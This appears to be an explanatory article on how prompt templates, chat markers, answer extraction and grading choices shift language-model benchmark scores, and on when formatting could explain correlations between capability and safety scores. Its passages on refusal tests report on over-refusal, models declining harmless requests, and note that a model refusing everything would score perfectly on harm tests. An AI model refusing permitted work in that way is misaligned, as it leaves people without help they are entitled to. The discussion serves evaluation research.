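# Prompt templates and formatting as a common cause of AI safety and capability scores

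## Templates, answer formats and the scores they produce

A large language model is a program that writes a reply by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is and picking one. Developers, academics and government institutes measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the replies. The result is usually one number, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the share of dangerous requests it turns down. That number depends on the format of the test as well as on the model, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model alone. The format is everything about how the tester presents an item and takes the answer, apart from the item's content.

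### One question, several strings

Take a harmless question: which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? The options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. In the benchmark's data file this is just a record holding the question, the options and the position of the right one. A tester could send the question bare:

```
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
```

Nothing in that string marks it as a test item. "Carbon dioxide" is a plausible continuation, but so is a second quiz question or the opening of a school essay. Testers therefore insert each record into a prompt template: fixed text, labels, separators and layout that stay the same for every question. LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats*, part of the manual for a widely used testing library from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, gives a standard multiple-choice layout that turns the record into this:

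```
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer:
```

A letter is now the obvious continuation. The layout has eleven settings. A tester can replace the letters with numbers or Roman numerals, add an instruction at the top, write "Q:" instead of "Question:", or end with "Option:" instead of "Answer:". A human examinee would hardly notice these changes.

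Prompts for chat models also need to be wrapped in a chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on conversations, written as messages with roles such as system, user and assistant. The model still reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and the chat template sets how the messages are written into that sequence. A typical template places the whole block above, from "Question:" to "Answer:", between markers that open and close the user's turn, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the tester leaves out that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

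The markers differ between models, even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which come from the same base model. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. OpenAI (2025) says its gpt-oss models will not work correctly without their own format, called harmony. In harmony, the model writes its reasoning in one labelled channel and its answer in another, so the program that reads the answer has to look in the right channel.

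A template mismatch can be hard to spot. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that a model may still answer a simple request under the wrong template while becoming less reliable overall. It may echo the user, ignore the system message or stop too early. He adds that stray whitespace can cause smaller but repeatable changes.

All of this still leaves the options on the page. The tester can also drop them and ask for free text:

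```
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
Answer:
```

or add an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a set sentence that contains the answer. The model now has to produce "carbon dioxide" without having seen it on a list, and somebody has to decide whether "CO2" counts.

### How a harness turns a reply into a score

The software that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the answers is an evaluation harness. LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* lays out the sequence: the program turns each record into one or more requests, collects the model's responses, filters them (by cutting out the answer letter, for instance), compares what remains with the correct answer and averages over the items. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the same procedure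 as nested functions:

S(m) = A( E( I( m, P(D) ) ) )

D is the dataset and P is the prompt specification. I is inference, which means running the model with settings such as the maximum reply length. E extracts and scores the answer, and A aggregates the results. The model, m, appears only once in the formula. Someone chooses every other part, and changing any of them can change S while m stays the same.

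Those choices vary even for a simple benchmark. The research group Epoch AI compared four public code bases that run GPQA-Diamond, 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Temperature, in the last column, controls how randomly the model picks each token.

| Code base | Request to the model | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Give the correct answer, thinking step by step | None | 0.0 for models reached over the internet |
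| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step; put "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Express the final answer as a letter (placed after the options) | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Put "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in scores between the prompts and temperatures it tried on one recent reasoning model, so these choices do not always matter.

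The system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, is often used to control the format of replies. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Wherever a program would compare the reply with a fixed label, they added system prompts such as "Respond only with a number" to get as many scorable replies as possible. A system prompt can also tell the model to be careful, which is hard to describe as formatting because it changes what the developer asks of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat website improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

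A tester often puts several solved questions before the real one, which makes a reply in the expected form more likely. Turning on the chat template in LM Evaluation Harness rewrites these examples as alternating user and assistant messages, unless the tester turns that off. It also changes the spacing before the answer. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates*, the program puts a space between "Answer:" and the answer whose probability it checks when there is no chat template, but replaces that space with an empty string when there is one, because the template handles the spacing. The program then checks the probability of "B" alone instead of a space followed by "B", and many models' vocabularies treat these as two different tokens. Somebody who compares a model with and without its chat template may therefore have changed the role markers, the separator and the layout of the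 examples all at once.

Reading the answer leaves the most room for disagreement. One approach looks at probabilities and the other at written text. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives a probability of 0.40 to the word "The" (as in "The gas is..."), 0.25 to "B", 0.10 to "A" and less to everything else. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post from 2023, describes three programs that scored the exam benchmark MMLU, and they would treat this model differently:

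- The benchmark's original code compared only the four letters. "B" comes out on top, so the model gets the point.
- HELM, Stanford University's harness, took the most probable next token from the whole vocabulary. That is "The", so the model gets nothing.
- EleutherAI's harness, as it stood in January 2023, compared the full text of the options, such as "B. Carbon dioxide". It added up the logarithms of the token probabilities, log P(answer) = Σ log P(token k | prompt and earlier tokens), and could divide by the number of tokens to adjust for length. The figures above do not settle which option wins.

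All three results were called "MMLU", but they ranked the models differently. EleutherAI's contributors have since changed their version to match the original.

Probabilities are not always available. EleutherAI's harness cannot use them with chat-completion interfaces, which accept a list of messages and are a common way to reach commercial models. The way a company serves its model can therefore determine which answer format a tester can use.

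When a model answers in written text, the harness usually searches the reply for a pattern such as "ANSWER: B". In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, a reply without the pattern counts as incorrect and adds zero to the average (UK AISI, *Scorers*). If B is carbon dioxide, the correct reply "Carbon dioxide, of course" therefore scores the same as the wrong reply "ANSWER: D". A reply that the program cannot read is called a parse failure, whatever it contains. For open-ended questions, testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the reply. This can be the same model that is being tested, as it is in Inspect unless the tester names another (UK AISI, *Tutorial*).

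Testers catch some of these problems. The LM Evaluation Harness guide *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* advises users with surprising results to inspect the prompts, the number of examples and the extraction filter, and to check the chat template if a chat model does worse than expected. This advice doesn't help when a wrong score looks reasonable, because users then have no reason to check.

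### Capability, safety and refusal

A capability score measures how well a model performs tasks. A familiar example is accuracy on MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 fields. A safety score measures whether a model behaves as it should. Higher scores indicate safer behaviour, so a tester who counts successful attacks reports the share of attacks that failed. Some safety tests are multiple-choice exams, such as BBQ, which tests for social bias. Others measure sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to favour.

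Many safety tests send a harmful request and check for a refusal, a reply that declines the request. Recognising a refusal takes judgement. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used the model GPT-4o to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer something else without answering the question. Both kinds of refusal counted. A judge model from a different developer agreed with GPT-4o in 95.2% of the cases it graded, but it failed to grade some of the 270 replies for safety reasons.

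Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, though the exact definition varies between papers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the term to harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts any refusal of a benign task, even when the task involves harmful material. Under the second definition, a model that will not count the words in a threatening letter has over-refused.

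A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so testers report over-refusal separately. Anthropic defines over-refusal as refusing to respond to benign prompts, and found very low rates of it in its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A model can do well on one measure and less well on the other. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

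### Correlating scores across models

To find out whether two tests measure related things, researchers make a table with one row per model and one column per test. Here is one with invented scores:

| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Capability rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 62 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 55 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 60 | 75 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 70 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| T | 90 | 82 | 5 | 5 |

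Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. It multiplies each model's deviation from the average capability score by its deviation from the average safety score, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1, and here it is about 0.85. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks. Without ties, it reduces to ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Only P and Q swap places between the two rankings, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Ranks suit benchmarks well because ten points on one test may not mean the same as ten points on another.

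In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this calculation to ask whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. This component captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capability score. They then computed the Spearman correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, treating values below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

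They worried that a developer could train a bigger model, watch a safety score go up and advertise the gain as safety research. They found a high correlation for many safety benchmarks and took it as a sign that those benchmarks mostly measure capability. A low correlation suggests that a benchmark measures something else, though not necessarily something worth measuring. A negative correlation means that more capable models behave worse.

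These figures are rough. If 26 models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with true values from about 0.14 to 0.74. Models from one developer are not independent, so Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families when they estimated the uncertainty in their correlations between model rankings on every pair of 56 benchmarks.

Testing more models would narrow that range, but it would not explain why the two columns are correlated. The same harness may have produced both. If a template, an answer format or a rule for reading answers shifts a model's capability and safety scores in the same direction, the two can correlate across models even where ability and safety are unrelated. Does this happen in practice, and is the effect large enough to explain a meaningful part of the correlations researchers report?

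## What it takes for formatting to be a common cause

Attributing a correlation between safety and capability scores to formatting means claiming that formatting affects both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this kind of explanation its standard form in *The Direction of Time* (1956).

### Reichenbach's principle

Suppose that two events, A and B, happen together more often than chance predicts, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). Suppose also that neither causes the other. According to Reichenbach, they then have a common cause, C, which happens before both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists four conditions that C must meet:

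- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations mean that C "screens off" A from B, so someone who knows whether C happened learns nothing more about B from also knowing whether A happened. The two inequalities mean that C makes both A and B more likely.

Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. Among the bad-food nights alone, the correlation disappears, because both fall ill with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8.

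A formatting mistake can be a common cause of two test scores. A laboratory that evaluates forty models might mistakenly send half of them prompts without a chat template. If the mistake lowers those twenty models' scores on both an exam and a refusal test, and ability and safety are otherwise unrelated, the two scores will correlate across all forty models but not within either group of twenty.

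There are more than two kinds of format, so the principle has to be extended from yes-or-no variables to variables with many values. In the extended version, holding the variable at any one value should remove the correlation. Unlike Reichenbach's four conditions, this version doesn't guarantee that A and B correlate. Formatting could affect both scores and still leave them uncorrelated, for instance if some formats move the scores in the same direction and others move them in opposite directions by the same amount.

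Two scores can also have several common causes, and holding one of them constant leaves any correlation the others produce. Model size is an obvious candidate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the general abilities researchers extract from tables of benchmark scores are often proxies for size. Unlike size, which stays the same across tests of a given model, format is part of the test, so a tester can change it without changing the model.

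### Mediators, moderators and noise

Formatting and its side effects can also shape a pair of scores in ways that do not make them a common cause.

A mediator sits between a cause and its effect. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an assessment of automated safety tests on small language models, found that ambiguous judgements of the models' replies were systematically related to model capability and evaluation difficulty, rather than being random labelling errors. This suggests a chain in which a weaker model writes a muddled reply, the grader cannot classify it, and the safety score changes. If so, capability affects the safety score through the clarity of the reply, which is the mediator. The last step is the least certain, because average safety scores were less consistently related to capability and difficulty than ambiguity was.

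Correlations alone cannot separate this chain from a common cause. Capability and safety become independent once clarity is held fixed, whether capability affects clarity and clarity affects the safety score, or clarity is a common cause of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion page, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, warns that something can meet all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. Unlike people who study storms or sick actors, testers can intervene by giving the same model the same questions in a new format and seeing whether both scores change. As long as they choose the format before they see any scores, the scores cannot have caused the choice.

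A moderator changes how strongly one thing depends on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on matched questions, asked once as multiple choice and once as open questions. On BBQ, the social-bias test, the models differed widely in multiple choice, where GPT-5.2 had a safety rate of only 90.0%. With open questions every model reached at least 97.5%, and two reached 100%. BBQ might therefore correlate with a capability test in one format and hardly at all in the other, simply because one format leaves so little difference between models. (The scoring changed too: fixed rules graded the multiple-choice answers, and an LLM judge graded the rest.)

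Independent noise in a safety or capability score cannot create a correlation between the two, but it weakens any correlation that exists. Random seeds are one source of such noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated requests with different seeds and found that models sometimes refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. The average rate of such flips was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A seed that happens to raise a model's score on a refusal test does not affect its MMLU score.

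### Splitting a score into parts

Telling these roles apart in real data requires a way to divide a score. Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, treats each score as a sum of parts with separate sources. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models that grade students' writing, and Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to benchmarks. A simplified version for one capability test and one safety test looks like this:

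capability score = μ + T + F + X + e

safety score = μ′ + T′ + F′ + X′ + e′

μ is the mean score over all models and formats. T is the model trait, or how far this model's average score over formats is above or below μ. F is the format main effect, which is the same for every model. X is the model-by-format interaction, the part of a format's effect that is specific to this model, and e is the error left over from a particular run. Primes mark the same quantities for the safety test.

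An invented example separates F from X. Three models take an exam in two formats:

| Model | Answer with a letter | Answer in free text | Change | Difference from the average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 60 | 50 | −10 | 0 |
| V | 70 | 66 | −4 | +6 |
| W | 80 | 64 | −16 | −6 |

The average change of −10 points is the main effect, and the last column shows the interaction. If formatting had only a main effect, the free-text scores would be 50, 60 and 70, with the models in the same order and the same distances apart. Because of the interaction, V overtakes W.

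Many measurements of prompt sensitivity do not make this distinction. *Brittlebench* (2026), for example, splits the variation in correct answers into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run noise. Its formula has no term for the model, so a large prompt component could mean that a rewording hurts all models equally or that it hurts some and helps others. These two cases have very different implications for a correlation across models.

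### Why a format that everyone shares drops out

Take a tester who runs every model in one format. F is then the same number for every model, and so is F′. A correlation uses only each model's deviation from the average, so subtracting the average removes F along with μ. If the errors on the two tests are independent of everything else, the covariance across models is:

Cov(capability, safety) = Cov(T, T′) + Cov(X, X′) + Cov(T, X′) + Cov(X, T′)

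The two mixed terms are zero if a model's sensitivity to the format has nothing to do with its ability or its safety. With that assumption, the correlation is:

r = [Cov(T, T′) + Cov(X, X′)] / √[(Var T + Var X + Var e) × (Var T′ + Var X′ + Var e′)]

A template's main effect, such as taking ten points off every model's exam score, does not change the correlation between that exam and a safety test. The same is true of the theatre troupe. If the food were bad every night, each actor would be ill on 80% of nights and both on 64%, exactly as expected if their illnesses were independent. Reichenbach's conditions account for this by requiring that C sometimes happens and sometimes does not. Kishore reaches the same result for ratings. When scores are used to rank or correlate, only the components that change the rank order count as error, and those that shift every score equally do not.

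Interactions that the two tests share add to the numerator of the formula and can produce a correlation where there would otherwise be none. Unrelated interactions only increase the denominator, which pulls r towards zero, as noise would.

The exam and the safety test share an interaction only if models that gain more than average from the format on the exam also gain more than average from it on the safety test. This could happen if some models had seen the harness's layout many times in training and others had not. The format would be constant, but how well each model suits it would vary and affect both scores. Psychologists call the resulting correlation a method effect, because it arises from measuring two things in the same way. Their classic tool for finding such effects is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) adapts to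 language models.

The assumption about the mixed terms may be wrong. If abler models coped better with an awkward format, for example, X would be related to T. The best evidence on this point does not show such a simple pattern. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 formats. The model that led under the standard format, gemma4-31b, also had the widest range across formats, from 31% to 89%. The models in tenth and eleventh place had the narrowest ranges, about 19 points.

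The 100% ceiling on scores causes another difficulty. If a change of format would add eight points to every model's score, models already at 97% can gain only three, so a main effect of format appears in the data as an interaction between format and model. Every model scores at least 97.5% on the open-question version of BBQ, which is high enough for this to matter.

### Which models get which format

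The result for a shared format applies only when the tester uses one format throughout. Published comparisons often use another arrangement, so different terms remain in the equation.

**One format for all models.** Using the same format for every model removes the main effects of formatting, but the choice of format can still change how the models rank. When Parupudi replaced letter labels with digits and kept the same question stem, the top place passed from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b in all six option orders, which a main effect could not have caused. Across the whole table, changing from the standard format to another reversed the ranking of about 29% of model pairs on average.

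It is also unclear what counts as one format. Chat models use different role markers, so giving them all an identical string puts some at a disadvantage. Giving each model its own chat template avoids that problem, but then part of the format changes with the model, and no analysis of the resulting scores can separate the effect of that part from the effect of the model.

When models or laboratories use different formats, format's main effects on the two scores, F and F′, vary from model to model, and Cov(F, F′) adds to the covariance of the scores. Suppose that models differ with a standard deviation of 10 points on each test, that their ability and safety are unrelated, and that half the laboratories use a format that adds 10 points to both scores. Each main effect is then 5 points above or below its average, with a variance of 25, and the correlation across all models is 25/(100 + 25)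 = 0.20. If the format adds 20 points, the correlation rises to 0.50. Among laboratories that use the same format, the correlation is still zero, so format meets Reichenbach's definition of a common cause exactly.

The two main effects can also have opposite signs. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, multiple choice gave MMLU scores 9.2 percentage points (pp) higher than open questions, but BBQ scores about 4.8 pp lower. If some laboratories used multiple choice for both tests and others used open questions for both, these shifts would lower the correlation. Laboratories also do not choose formats at random. One that trains strong models may also write its prompts more carefully, in which case T and F would be correlated.

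This is a realistic worry for safety scores in particular. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no broad safety protocol that developers and testers apply consistently to the leading models. Organisations use different judges, consider different attacks and allow attackers different numbers of attempts.

When one model is tested over many formats, T and T′ are constant and drop out of the covariance, which leaves Cov(F + X, F′ + X′), where X and X′ are that model's interactions with the formats. This correlation shows whether formatting moves the two scores together, not whether more capable models are safer. It can have the opposite sign to the correlation across models. For example, a laboratory might correctly find both that every template which raises a model's exam score also raises its refusal score, and that its more capable models refuse less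 often than its weaker ones.

Scores pooled from several studies reflect each study's format as well as its models, judge and date. Three studies that each find no correlation could show a strong one when combined, if the study with the most forgiving format has the highest averages on both tests. Kishore therefore adds the main effects back into the error when comparing studies that used different prompts. Ulurmak and Kurban chose not to calculate a pooled effect because the studies in their survey differed too much in benchmarks, judges and attacks.

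Safety and capability scores can also correlate because both rise over time, regardless of format. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate in any sample of years even though they are causally unrelated. If developers improve exam scores and refusal rates from year to year for separate reasons, the two will correlate in results pooled across years.

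### How much a correlation can move

A numerical example makes the single-format case concrete. Let the trait variance be 1 and the interaction variance 0.5 for each score, with no other error, so that each score has a total variance of 1.5. If ability and safety are unrelated and the interactions are identical, r = (0 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.33. If the interactions are equal in size but opposite in sign, so that a format which suits a model on the exam hurts it on the safety test, r = −0.33. The same calculation for other true correlations gives:

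| True correlation between the traits | Observed, fully shared interactions | Observed, independent interactions | Observed, opposite interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| −0.3 | 0.13 | −0.20 | −0.53 |

Formatting can therefore inflate a correlation, hide it or reverse it. When the true correlation is 0.6, opposite interactions reduce the observed correlation to almost zero. The bottom row is perhaps the most worrying. More capable models really are less safe there, but the shared interactions change the correlation from −0.3 to 0.13, so a reader would conclude that safety improves slightly with capability. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2021), in *The biasing effect of common method variance*, proved for measurement in general that a shared method can make a negative correlation appear positive.

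Every number in the table is a weighted average of the correlation between the traits, which has a weight of 1/1.5, or two thirds, and the correlation between the interactions, which has a weight of one third. The observed value is too high when the interactions correlate more strongly than the traits do, too low when they correlate less strongly, and correct when the two correlations match. *Common Method Bias*, a review of the problem in organisational research (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024), gives the same rule.

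Shifts of this size would change published conclusions. A benchmark with a true correlation of 0.3 would measure well above Ren and colleagues' threshold of 0.4 if the interactions were shared, and one with a true correlation of 0.6 would measure right at the threshold if the interactions were independent. The comparison is rough because Ren and colleagues computed their correlations on ranks.

The example's interaction, half as large as the trait, is close to what Podsakoff and colleagues found in research mostly on people and organisations. They averaged seven analyses of earlier research and attributed 41% of the variance to the trait, 24% to the method and 33% to random error, so the method effect was about 0.6 times as large as the trait. But random error was larger still, and it lowers correlations, which can offset the inflation from a shared method. With those proportions, a fully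 shared method would turn a true correlation of 0 into about 0.24, but would turn 0.6 into about 0.5. However, questionnaires given to employees are not much of a guide to prompts given to language models.

Some researchers in that field doubt that the method matters so much. *Method Variance in Organizational Research* calls it an urban legend that a shared method automatically affects all the variables it measures, and argues that bias comes from the interplay between a particular trait and a particular method. The equation supports the sceptics' view here, at least when every model gets the same format. Two tests can use an identical template and have unrelated interactions, so a shared template does not by itself show that formatting inflated anything.

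### The argument in four premises

To explain a correlation between safety and capability scores by formatting, all four of these statements have to be true:

1. Formatting moves capability scores.
2. Formatting moves safety scores.
3. The effects are shared, so that what raises one score tends to raise the other, or consistently lowers it.
4. The shared effects are large beside the real differences between models.

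The requirements for formatting to be a common cause depend on how the testers assigned formats. If laboratories used different formats, a format's main effects (its average effects across models) are enough. If everyone used the same format, the requirements apply to the interactions between format and model, so the format must change some models' safety and capability scores more than others'. A study which finds that a template lowers every model's score by about ten points doesn't show this.

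It is much harder to test whether the effects are shared than whether they exist. The test needs capability and safety scores from the same models under the same changes of format, and enough models to estimate a correlation between interactions. Parupudi covers 12 models and 26 formats, but only multiple-choice questions and no refusals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* has both kinds of score but only five models. A template that disturbs both an exam and a refusal test is a common cause only if its effects on the two scores are correlated across models. The third premise therefore doesn't follow from the first two, though it is easy to assume that it does.

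The false correlation that formatting can create depends on how large its effects are relative to the differences between models. Messing reanalysed a coding-agent benchmark on which 17 models ran under six harnesses, and estimated that the model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. (An agent's harness includes its tools as well as its prompts, so this is more than formatting.) Suppose a safety test had an interaction of the same size, fully shared with the coding benchmark, and the traits the two tests measure were unrelated. If those traits had a standard deviation of 10 points on both tests, the false correlation would be 12.25/112.25, or 0.11. If they had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the false correlation would be 0.33.

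In some tests the effects are small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Part of that shift is a main effect, because more specific prompts raised scores on average. Models in the middle of the ranking still changed places because their scores were close together.

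The answer also depends on which changes count as formatting. In Messing's experiment with MMLU, average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts, and the prompt terms contributed 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off at the length limit. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished replies as wrong, the prompt terms would have contributed 70% of the variance.

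## How much formatting moves capability scores

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and option labels of a prompt moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, by 76 percentage points on one task. This is the best-known figure for prompt sensitivity, but it is a worst case from a model that is now old.

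### FormatSpread

To make sure that their formats all meant the same thing, Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules for generating prompts. A format consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules allow a different separator, different capitals, a different gap between fields, or Roman numerals instead of letters, but they never replace one descriptor with another. These two formats are therefore equivalent:

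```
passage:<text>
 answer:<text>
```

```
passage <text>
 answer <text>
```

On a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involves, the format with colons scored 4.3% and the one without them scored 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25% if the four kinds were equally common, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards wrong labels. These scores came from comparing the probabilities of the valid answers. In the paper's examples for written replies, where the program checks whether the reply starts with the correct label, the colons raised the score from 33.2% to 61.2%.

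Sclar and colleagues call the accuracy gap between the best and worst format the spread. Measuring it exactly would require running every format on every question, so their program, FormatSpread, estimates it using a method called Thompson sampling. The program tries a format on a small batch of questions and updates its estimate of that format's accuracy. To choose the next format, it draws a random value from each format's range of plausible accuracies and picks the format with the highest value. It uses half of the answers to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats came within 4 points.

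They tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and on GPT-3.5. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. With 320 formats per task, the median was well above that for LLaMA-2-70B and slightly below it for GPT-3.5:

| Model | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 17.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 56.2 |

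The largest spreads compare the best and worst of many formats on the most sensitive of many tasks, so a format picked at random will usually score much closer to the average. In a separate analysis of 30 tasks with 500 formats each, the median standard deviation was about 4 points.

### Formats that suit one model and not another

A large spread could come from a main effect of format, meaning that a given format raises or lowers every model's score by about the same amount. Such an effect drops out of a correlation across models when they all get the same format. Sclar and colleagues have evidence that the spread mostly doesn't come from a main effect. They took pairs of formats in which the first did worse than the second on one model, and checked how often the same was true on another model. The order would hold nearly every time if formatting had only a main effect, and half the time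 if its effects on the two models were unrelated.

LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B agreed on which of two formats scored higher for 57% of format pairs, and LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B agreed for 56%. Even Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version agreed for only 61%. The true agreement is probably a little higher, because some pairs must have been nearly tied and chance decides the order of those. Still, this is direct evidence of a strong interaction between model and format.

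The prompt format also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) repeated this test on newer models with five cognitive tasks and 30 prompt variations. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B swapped places with probability 0.16, even with a threshold of 10 points instead of 2.

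Reversals are rarer in a study that averages over small changes first. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) gave 15 open models multiple-choice questions in four wordings and four option orders, once with no solved examples and once with two. In 16 of 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, two models switched order between these two settings by more than statistical error could explain. On the science benchmark ARC-Easy, for example, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points without examples and led by 16.6 points with two.

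Most of the 16 reversals involve one model, Llama-3.2-3B, so they don't show that rankings in general are fragile. On ARC, Li and Ni traced Llama's drop to the placement of the two examples, which they had written into the same message as the question. The drop disappeared when they gave the examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead.

### With and without the chat template

Using a chat template can lower a model's maths scores, even though developers train chat models on a particular template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) needed a sound baseline for reproducing a method that skips and repeats a model's layers. They gave six models the same 200 maths questions with the same prompt text, with and without the template. Accuracy was lower with the template for all six. The drops ranged from 0.5 points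 (one question) for Qwen3-8B to 39 points for Qwen3-32B, which went from 40% to 1%.

The test unusually limited replies to 50 tokens and required the answer in a box, written as \boxed{} in LaTeX. A model that starts by explaining its reasoning runs out of tokens and gets no credit. This often happened to Qwen3-32B even without the template, whose accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 5.6% to 37.0% when the limit was raised to 1,024 tokens. The chat template may well make a model more likely to explain its reasoning first, though Westerhoff and colleagues did not break down the replies from this comparison.

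Their larger test, on 10,000 questions, suggests that the chat template does not in itself harm accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the six prompts they tried. The first prompt requires the answer to be "formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}". The second adds a solved example, "What is 1+1?", to the same text. The third uses the chat template and gives that example as an earlier turn, with slightly different wording, and a different program graded the answers.

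| Model | Instruction only | Example in the text | Example as a chat turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 16.3 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

With the instruction alone, the largest model ranks second to last. Qwen2.5-3B wrote no box in 99.5% of its replies, and Qwen3-8B copied the word "ANSWER" into the box in 44% of them. Adding the example fixes nearly all of these problems, though Qwen3-32B still often runs out of space unless the example is given as a chat turn. The prompt changes hardly affect LLaMA-3.2-3B. The Spearman correlation between the first and third columns is only 0.14, but between the second and third it is 0.89, so the model rankings mostly agree once the prompt shows the answer format.

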